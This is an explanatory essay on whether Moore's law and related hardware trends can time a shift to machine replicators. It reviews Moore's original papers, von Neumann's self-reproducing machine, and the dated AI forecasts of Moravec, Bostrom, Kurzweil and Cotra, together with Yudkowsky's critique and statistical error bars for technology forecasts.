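# Whether Moore's law and similar hardware trends can time a transition to non-biological replicators

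## The question and the terms it needs

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a roughly fixed interval. The engineer Gordon Moore first put the interval at one year and later at two. Moore's law is the best known hardware trend, meaning a regular change over time in some measure of computing hardware. Since the 1980s, writers on artificial intelligence have used such trends to estimate when machines will match human intelligence and how fast events will move after that.

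For about half a century, human engineers designed each generation of chips, and density doubled about every two years. If programs running on the newest chips took over the design of the next ones, the doubling time might shrink, because each new chip would also speed up the programs designing its successor. It might stay the same, because factories and test runs would take as long as before. It might even lengthen, if the remaining improvements are harder to find. The two-year figure is consistent with any of these outcomes, because it measures only how fast chips improved, not the causes of the improvement.

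The programs would also be easier to duplicate than the engineers, because a company would need only another machine to run a second copy, rather than having to find another good engineer. That makes the programs candidates for what biologists call replicators. The question about chip design therefore leads to the larger question of whether hardware trends can be used to predict the date or speed of a transition in which machines copy the things that do the work.

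### What Moore wrote in 1965 and changed in 1975

Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) is mainly about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. But past some point, too many of the finished chips are faulty, and the cost per component rises again. At any time, then, there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been roughly doubling every year. Moore expected that rate to stay "nearly constant for at least ten years", which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

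Moore's forecast proved correct, though it was based on little evidence. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points on Moore's graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, represents a single component, before integrated circuits existed.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, asked where the doublings had come from. Annual doubling since 1959 meant a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly a matter of wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other causes, and it was nearly used up: Moore thought it had perhaps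 another factor of four to give. Without it, the slope would fall to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The arithmetic roughly bears this out, since a 640-fold rise over sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years. (The 18 months that people often quote came from Moore's colleague David House, who was talking about speed and not about components.)

Moore's 1975 paper is a better guide to the present question than the famous one, because in it he split the trend into its causes and asked which would last, rather than only extending the line. A regime, here, is a period in which the same kind of cause produces a trend. An extrapolation is only as reliable as the assumption that the regime will continue.

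Some of the regularity of Moore's law came from coordination among companies rather than from technology. Brooks describes how chip makers used the law as a shared timetable. Makers of memory chips that held 16,000 bits knew when customers would expect 64,000 and when to have samples ready, and computer designers planned machines around parts that did not exist yet. The companies also reached a consensus on when the pace should slow a little. Programs that design chips might keep to the same timetable, but the past record gives no particular reason to think so.

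### Three quantities that people call Moore's law

Forecasts often start with one hardware trend and end with another. Moore wrote about density, the number of components (today usually transistors) on a chip. Density alone does not determine what a buyer gets for the money.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines computation per dollar as the calculations per second that each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU buys. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. The measure uses theoretical peak speed and the purchase price, so it leaves out electricity costs and the gap between peak and actual performance. The research group Epoch AI found that performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Older estimates of the doubling time vary. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*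 lists one of 2.32 years, for the history of ordinary processors, and another of 4.4 years.

The third quantity is training compute, the total number of calculations used to make one AI model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months.

The differences are large enough to wreck a forecast. Suppose someone believes that machine intelligence needs a thousand times more of "computing power" than there is today, which is ten doublings:

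| Quantity | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, Moore's 1975 rate | 2 years | 20 years |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Computation per dollar, slowest estimate above | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5.2 months | a little over 4 years |

The last row differs from the others because it depends on spending as well as hardware. If chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year while training runs grow fivefold, the remaining growth, more than threefold a year, must come mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer. Companies can triple their spending every year for a few years, but not for thirty. Chip density and computation per dollar can also follow different trends. Brooks declared Moore's law over after fifty years because the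 features on a chip were nearing the smallest possible size, yet computation per dollar kept rising.

### What a replicator is

In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) argued that genes drive evolution because they are replicators, and that any other replicator would start its own evolution. His example was the meme, a unit of culture such as a tune, an idea or a way of making pots, which spreads from brain to brain by imitation. He noted that language changes orders of magnitude faster than genes do. He also wrote that once a new kind of evolution begins, it will "in no necessary sense be subservient to the old." The worry about extrapolation stems from this, because if a new replicator evolves at its own speed, the speed of the old one may be no guide to it.

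In a later book, Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). A photocopied memo meets that definition. Evolution also requires that the copies vary and that the variations affect how often further copying happens. The stricter sense that includes these conditions is the useful one here. A non-biological replicator is one copied by machines rather than by cells or human brains.

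A program can count as a replicator even though it needs a computer, a power supply and usually a person to start it, because genes need help as well. An article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no biologist ever thought a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start replicating on its own; it needs the elaborate machinery of the cell. The same article covers a dispute about whether natural selection requires replicators at all, or only some looser kind of reproduction. That dispute matters little for timing, which depends on how long a round of copying takes and which parts of it still need a person.

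### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Could a machine build a complete copy of itself, even in principle? If it works from a description of itself, that description seems to need to include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann had a way out by 1948. Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, imagined a reservoir full of simple parts, about a dozen kinds, and a machine made of these components:

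- A constructor, A, which reads an instruction and builds whatever machine the instruction describes.
- A copier, B, which duplicates any instruction without acting on it.
- A controller, C, which has A build the new machine, then has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and turns it loose.

We can call the three together D. If we add an instruction describing D to the machine, it builds another D and gives it a copy of the instruction, so the offspring can reproduce too. This is not circular, because the instruction describes only D and does not have to describe itself. The machine uses the instruction twice, following it to build the new D and copying it for the offspring.

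Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene. A random change to it will usually ruin the machine, just as most serious mutations ruin an organism. But the instruction can also describe an extra device, F, which the machine builds alongside its offspring. A change to that part of the instruction alters F without affecting reproduction, so a line of such machines could vary without dying out. He also suspected that machines below some threshold of complexity can only make things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make things as complex as themselves or more so.

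Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, whose history of the field includes the chapter *From Idea to Reality*, note that the design has no account of fuel or energy and no means of repair. They also separate logical self-reproduction, which happens in software, from physical self-reproduction. That distinction matters a great deal for timing, because the spread of a program is limited by the number of computers available to hold it, while a metal machine can multiply only as fast as metal is supplied.

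### A third replicator, and three candidates

In *Temes*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore claims that a new replicator is already emerging. In her account, genes came first and built bodies, then one species began to imitate, which gave rise to memes. Now computers copy, vary and select digital information, and she calls this information temes, short for technological memes. *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes* later changes the name to tremes, because people kept misspelling temes. Her 2010 example was the search engine, which uses its own rules to assemble a new set of pages for every query.

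Many researchers never accepted that memes, the step before temes, are replicators. Blackmore lists the standard complaints herself: memes have no clear boundaries, they do not form lineages, and people reconstruct them instead of copying them accurately. The last complaint mostly doesn't apply to digital files, which machines copy almost perfectly, so one can doubt memes and still take temes seriously. A harder problem is that, as she conceded at the time, people still did most of the varying and selecting, and kept the power stations running. She also gives no rate or date, and suggests only that the new process will be faster. Her claim does provide a way to assess any candidate replicator, which is to ask whether the copying, the variation and the selection each go on without people.

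There are three main candidates for non-biological replicators. Copied AI programs are the simplest. Someone trains a program once and then runs as many copies as the hardware allows, though whether today's systems already count as replicators is a separate argument. A brain emulation would be a program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work, so copying the file would produce another such worker. Self-building industry means factories that make more factories. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle discuss a lunar factory that people might control from outside at first and that could later control itself. They stress that a factory able to make only itself would be of little use, and that it must also make other products, as von Neumann's machine does with its extra device F.

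Hardware trends matter more for programs and emulations than for factories. Programs and emulations run on chips, so the price of computation directly affects how many there can be. A factory also needs ore, energy and machine tools, and cheaper chips help mainly with its control system. People who use Moore's law to date the arrival of non-biological replicators have usually assumed, without saying so, that the replicators will be software.

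### Earliest date, expected date, limit on pace

A transition here is the change from one regime to another as a new kind of replicator takes over work that an older kind used to do. It has a beginning and a speed. People infer three kinds of constraint on its timing from hardware trends.

An earliest date is a year before which an event cannot happen. For example, von Neumann designed a version of his machine on a grid of cells. Taylor and Dorin report that one machine with its instruction tape needed about 200,000 cells, far beyond the computers of the 1950s. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995. Someone in 1955 who knew the number of cells and trusted a hardware trend could have named the earliest year the machine could run. But that would not have been a reason to expect it that year, because someone also had to want to write the program.

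An expected date is a best guess at when something will happen. Moore's forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 gave one, and the dates that memory makers planned around were others. Getting an expected date for machine intelligence from the same kind of curve also requires assuming that hardware is the last missing ingredient, or that the others will arrive at about the same time.

A limit on pace concerns how fast a transition proceeds once it has started. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If each running copy of a program needs a fixed amount of computing power, the number of copies cannot double much faster than that for long. The limit fails if programs come to need less computing power per copy, or if the copies work on chip-making and shorten the doubling time.

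A trend can support one of these and not another. Earliest and expected dates mostly concern the period before the transition, when human engineers are still doing the work that made the trend, so the extrapolation stays within the conditions that produced it. A limit on pace applies afterwards, when those conditions may have ended. One can therefore consistently use Moore's law to guess when machines will be able to do research and refuse to use it for what they do next. One could also think that nobody can date the start of the transition and still trust that its pace will be limited by the years it takes to build power stations.

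The border between the regimes is unlikely to be sharp, however. In 1965 Moore was already wondering whether automated design procedures might turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit with no special engineering. The more of this work programs do before the supposed transition, the less useful the old interval is, even for estimating when the transition will arrive.

The main participants in the debate use past trends differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation a human brain performs and extended the hardware curve to the point where machines would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much the same with a longer curve, which includes the technologies that came before the chip and continues past human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that a trend produced by human researchers need not hold for researchers who think faster. The economist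 Robin Hanson also extrapolates, but from the growth of the whole economy, including the earlier changes in growth rate that came with farming and industry.

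## Dating machine intelligence by the hardware it needs

The oldest way to get a date for machine intelligence out of a hardware trend is to compare computers with brains. The argument has three premises:

- Some known amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence. Call this amount the threshold.
- The hardware trend gives the year when the threshold becomes affordable.
- Suitable software will exist by that year.

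If all of these assumptions hold, the hardware trend gives an expected date for machine intelligence. Without the assumption about software, it can give at most an earliest date, and only if the threshold is the least computation that could produce machine intelligence. An estimate of how much computation would be enough doesn't establish that minimum, because far less might also be enough.

### Estimating the threshold

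In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

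Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weak step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls how his estimate changed. He first compared switching operations in brains and circuits in 1974 and got 10¹². For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

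Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had the chess-playing power of a general-purpose computer running at about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He may be right, but nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

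In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated this as an upper bound and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower one, so two reasonable methods gave estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

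Both figures are for running a mind. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost of training one. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes her method. Cotra estimated how much computation a brain performs, then how much training a neural network of that power would need with 2020 methods. She then allowed for later improvements in algorithms and estimated when somebody could afford the training.

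Since nobody knew how much computation training would take, Cotra made several guesses, the "anchors" of the title, and weighted them. Some depended on how far ahead the program had to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, more than nine-tenths of it by nematode worms.

### The dates that came out

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, $10 million would buy a supercomputer powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 would buy a personal computer with the same power by 2030. That ten-thousandfold fall in price over twenty years means computation per dollar doubles every 18 months. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quotes Moravec's passage in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

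By 1998 Moravec thought the doubling time had shrunk to 12 months. A personal computer then ran a little over 100 million instructions a second, about a millionth of his new threshold, so reaching it would take twenty more doublings. That would happen around 2017 at one doubling a year, or in 2027 at one every 18 months, and Moravec's own estimate was the 2020s.

Kurzweil's figures fall between Bostrom's bounds. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the brain performs 2×10¹⁶ operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. By 2049, he expected the same money to buy ten billion times as much computing power. That is 33 doublings in 26 years, or about one every nine months on average, because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put human-level machine intelligence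 at 2029, which gave the software some years to catch up with the hardware.

| Forecast | Threshold (operations per second) | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 18 months (implied) | before 2010 for $10 million; 2030 for $1,000 |
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | 12 to 18 months | 2004 to 2008, fastest supercomputer |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 12 to 18 months | 2015 to 2024, fastest supercomputer |
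| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 2020s, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2×10¹⁶ | about 9 months after 2023 (implied) | 2023, for $1,000 |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 10¹⁵ to run, plus the cost of training | 30 months | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 |

Only Cotra's row gives dates for the AI itself. The others give dates for hardware, though readers have often taken them as dates for AI. Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, but Christiano says this misreads Moravec's sentence about supercomputers. Bostrom's upper dates extend Moore's law as far as 2024, although he wrote that it probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, which ended in 2012.

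The table also shows that the date depends heavily on the buyer's budget. In the 1988 forecast, the $1,000 machine arrives twenty years after the $10 million one. Moravec came to think that the cheap machine was the one that mattered, since nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. This was a mistake. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on training a single model, because they can copy the result and spread the cost over all the copies. Moravec partly anticipated this in his 1998 paper, where he expected manufacturers to do the training on big computers at the factory and copy the results into large numbers of robots.

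Two thresholds matter for non-biological replicators: the computation needed to train the first capable program and the computation needed to run each copy of it.

### Why the software was supposed to be ready

Moravec gave a reason to expect software to keep up with hardware. He points out that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the ones AI researchers used stayed at around 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because budgets fell as fast as the machines improved. In his view, the field had mostly been waiting for more powerful computers during those thirty years. After 1990, the power available to researchers began doubling every year, and programs started to read text, transcribe speech and drive cars across the country.

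He also noticed that better hardware changed how people wrote the software. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed letters relied on hand-built feature detectors. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. If computing power lets learning replace hand-written rules, some of the software problem goes away as the hardware improves. This described the next 28 years pretty well.

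Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, hardware trends can't date machine intelligence, because computers became powerful enough long ago. Bostrom did give a date for the software, guessing that neuroscience would know enough about the brain's learning rules by 2012, but he called this "a wild guess".

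### What an error in the threshold does to the date

Each factor of two in the threshold moves the date by one doubling time. A thousandfold error in the threshold is about ten doublings, which moves the date by about 15 years if computation per dollar doubles every 18 months, or 25 years if it doubles every 30 months, as Cotra assumed. Bostrom's two bounds, for example, are a thousandfold apart, and at 18 months per doubling he dated them to 2008 and 2024.

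The bounds also changed. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported on the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate neurons in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2×10¹⁹ operations a second, or 200,000 times Moravec's figure. That is nearly 18 doublings, or another 26 years at the 18-month rate.

Because hardware grows exponentially, an error of a factor of 200,000 in the hardware estimate shifts the predicted date by only a generation. That may be accurate enough for a claim like "sometime in the next hundred years", but not for a specific date.

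### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky denies that there is a fixed hardware threshold to estimate, because the hardware a project needs depends on how much its designers know. In his essay, a dialogue with mostly imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he splits the date into three factors: the computing power available, the growth of knowledge about minds and algorithms, and the computing power needed to build AI at each level of knowledge. People can graph the first. The second is much harder to graph, and he says we know almost nothing about the third. AI arrives when the rising line of available hardware meets the falling line of required hardware, so a forecaster who can draw only the rising line can't say where they cross.

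He illustrates this with a joke called Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true, we would know that the danger was growing, but we still couldn't date the disaster, because nobody knows today's required IQ. Estimating it in five different ways and averaging the answers would not help.

Yudkowsky objects to using the brain as a guide to the hardware that AI requires. He argues that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody thinks AI had to wait until engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The energy comparison seems silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how they use computation, so comparing them on computation seems more reasonable, but it is no more informative.

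He does think that a skilled enough designer could get by with less computation than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do in sequence. But real designers may also need far more computation than a brain uses. He suggests that in 1960, the known method requiring the least computation would have been to rerun evolution on an enormous computer. By this account, gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections, cut that requirement by about ten orders of magnitude within sixty years, although the brain had not changed.

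### Replies to Yudkowsky

In the most popular comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defends forecasts that start with hardware. Progress in AI depends on computing power, human research effort and time. Over the field's history, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and human labor by only a few. Shulman argues that because computing power changed most, it probably accounts for most of the progress and deserves most of a forecaster's attention. Hardware also drives some of the software progress, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and find methods that only work well at scale.

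Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms, so software can improve even when the workforce does not grow. She asked whether the classic search method of chess programs could match AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind built with neural networks, if it had a large but not extreme advantage in computing power.

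Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on computation needed to win in 1995 by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for playing as well as a 1995 champion. Software looks much more important for playing as well as a 2015 champion, because the old program can't make good use of that much computing power, however cheap it gets. I read this as support for both sides, since hardware accounted for most of the progress along the way, but anyone who extrapolated from the old program would have been wrong.

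Cotra's report estimates the cost of one brute-force route to transformative AI. In defence of the estimate, she argued that somebody may well have taken that route, or found a cheaper one, by the time somebody can afford it. On this reading, the calculation gives a rough latest date for AI, not an earliest one.

Yudkowsky imagines Open Philanthropy presenting this to him as a "soft upper bound". He answers that it assumes the brute-force route works at all. If the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were scaled up to the size of a brain, he expected it to level off at about the performance one might imagine for a GPT-4. He was too pessimistic. The leading systems of 2026 use newer training methods, but they are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they have gone far past that level.

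He also concedes in the dialogue that he can't call the estimate predictably too late if it gives no information about timing. He settles for saying that the method is uninformative and that, for other reasons, he expects AI sooner than Cotra does.

### How the forecasts look at the end of 2026

Moravec's hardware dates have held up well. In 2004, he could point to a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about six million dollars and ran at over 10 trillion operations a second. That met his 1988 forecast for a $10 million machine years early. The $1,000 machine is roughly on schedule too. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 with a peak of about 8×10¹³ operations a second, so $1,000 bought about half of Moravec's 1998 threshold. Kurzweil's forecast of 2×10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 in 2023 was too optimistic by a factor of several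 hundred.

The fastest supercomputer passed Bostrom's lower bound in 2005, but he noted in a postscript that year that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. More than twenty years after supercomputers passed the bound, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but people still disagree about whether any of them counts as human-level AI. The supercomputer version of the forecast, taken as an expected date for the AI, was wrong by decades. The personal computer version, which gives a date of 2030, could still be about right.

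The median date in Cotra's forecast has not arrived, but it already looks too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes this to underestimated growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He uses John Crox's comparison of a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year.

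Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%, a tripling each year. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because a program that could transform the economy seemed harder to improve than one with a simple benchmark. Alexander cites later research showing the opposite pattern, with slow progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already found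 most of the savings, and fast progress at the frontier.

The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Alexander puts the required increase at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, that takes just under 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year (about 2042) and just under 12 years at 10.7-fold (about 2032). Crox's rerun of the full model gives 2030. At the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the threshold moves the date by less than three years. Faster growth therefore makes the forecast depend less on the threshold and more on how long the growth lasts.

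Yudkowsky had identified the weak parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress, in 2021. He argued that if algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, they had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. Someone should then have been able to match any AI result of 2021 using 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing power, which he found absurd. If efficiency had instead tripled every year, it would have grown by a factor of about 14 million over those fifteen years.

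However, this diagnosis is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions could shift estimates of software progress by close to an order of magnitude. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, or from a few methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In the second case, software progress depends partly on hardware progress, so a model that multiplies the two as separate terms will attribute some of the effect of one to the other.

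David Schneider-Joseph also questioned the threshold, in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra estimated the efficiency of machines relative to brains by drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the model starts counting algorithmic progress from 2020. Moving that starting point by twenty years changes the threshold about 190-fold, even at Cotra's slow rate.

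*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further, arguing that the threshold was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the method that produced them is faulty. The critique also points to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. It improved AI systems without a matching increase in training, which was the quantity Cotra's model tracked. Alexander grants that this was a real change but doubts it was large enough to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. He adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days, barely changes the result.

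Nobody can settle the argument about the threshold until the AI in question exists. People can find errors in estimates of hardware and software growth sooner, because they can measure those rates every year.

### The record of dated predictions

Cotra's median forecast was about thirty years away when she published it. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious and cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years ahead. Moravec's dates moved later over time, though they don't fit the rule neatly. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could assemble the hardware in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was about twenty years.

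In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts contradicted one another widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. These findings are a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it, but a weaker reason to reject any particular calculation, since a sound method could also give a date 15 to 25 years away.

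Forecasts still disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047. That median had moved 13 years closer in one year. They also note that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against.

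### Earliest date, expected date or neither

The brain shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for intelligence, but another kind of machine might need less, so the brain comparison does not give a strict earliest date. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, and nobody has shown that such a book is impossible.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that some amounts of computing power are too small for human-level intelligence with the methods known at a given time. Someone in 1970 could have said correctly that no program anyone then knew how to write would reach human level at 1 MIPS, and could have used the hardware trend to estimate when researchers would have more computing power. That date would have been useful only until someone found a better method.

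Forecasting an expected date for machine intelligence also requires estimating software progress, and most of the forecast then concerns factors other than hardware. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. Computation per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, which accounts for about a sixth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Better software accounts for nearly half, and bigger budgets and longer training runs account for the rest. Moore's law alone can therefore give an earliest date, assuming known methods, but not an expected date.

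## How far ahead hardware trends can be forecast

An estimate of the earliest date for machine intelligence depends on the hardware trend continuing until that date. The trend is easiest to forecast within a single regime, while human engineers do the research. If it is hard to predict even then, it will be at least as hard to predict across a transition to non-biological replicators.

### Moore's law with error bars

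The usual way to extend Moore's law is to draw a straight line through past data on a logarithmic graph and continue it. This gives a date but no margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked one out in *How predictable is technological progress?* They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The setback from a bad year is therefore permanent, whereas costs that followed a straight line would return to it.

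To test the model, Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors, solar panels and milk. For every possible past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes in cost, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

In the simplest version of the model, the error grows like this:

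Expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term in the brackets reflects how shocks accumulate. The second reflects uncertainty about the true drift, since a small error in estimating it grows with the length of the forecast. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the brackets come to 100 with five yearly changes and about 31 with 37. The typical error scales with the square root of that value, so the longer record cuts it by almost half.

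The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term for these runs and tuned its strength until the predicted errors matched the real ones. Their choice of technologies is more of a concern than this tuning, which set only one number using more than 6,000 forecasts. They dropped 13 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. This could have excluded a technology that improved for a while and then stalled, although a forecaster during the good years would have had no reason to leave it out. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at the longer horizons tended to be a little slower than forecast.

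### Ten and twenty years of cheaper transistors

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast for solar panels and none for computers, but their figures for transistors are enough to make one. Over a 38-year record, the price of a transistor fell about 39% a year, halving every 17 months, with yearly shocks of about 24%. The full formula, including the term for runs of good and bad years, then gives these ranges:

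| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range | The range as years of average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 times cheaper | 15 to 1,500 times cheaper | 5 to 15 years |
| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | 600 to 800,000 times cheaper | 13 to 27 years |

A price forecast that spans a factor of more than a thousand is much more useful for predicting timing than for predicting price. The hardware of 20 years from now should be somewhere between what the central line shows for year 13 and year 27. When prices change quickly, a large error in price corresponds to a modest error in date. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, roughly in proportion. Hardware prices are therefore harder to predict than chemical prices, but the dates at which they reach a given level need not be harder to predict.

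Computer memory prices provide a rough check on such forecasts. A forecast made in 2005 with the drift and shocks that Farmer and Lafond report for memory chips would have predicted memory about 8,000 times cheaper by 2025, with a 95% range from 25 times to more than two million times. A gigabyte cost somewhat over $100 in 2005 and about $3 in early 2025. After inflation, that is a fall of between 50 and 100 times, which is within the range but near the bottom. Memory took 20 years to make about as much progress as the central forecast predicted for the first nine or ten, so an event that the forecast dated to 2025 would not have happened by then.

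Forecasts get vague quickly as they reach further ahead. In *Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) thought it safe to predict that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997, but they also gave a figure of ten billion times if Moore's law held at 60% a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. The lower one already looks far too low. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a peak speed several hundred thousand times that of Moravec's 1998 personal computer, though peak arithmetic on a graphics card is not quite comparable to instructions on an ordinary processor.

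### Forecasting events instead of prices

Most people want to know when somebody will build a particular thing, and forecasts of that kind have a worse record than forecasts of a narrow quantity such as the price of a transistor. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a 2013 test by Fye and colleagues. They counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could be six years early or late and still pass. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more.

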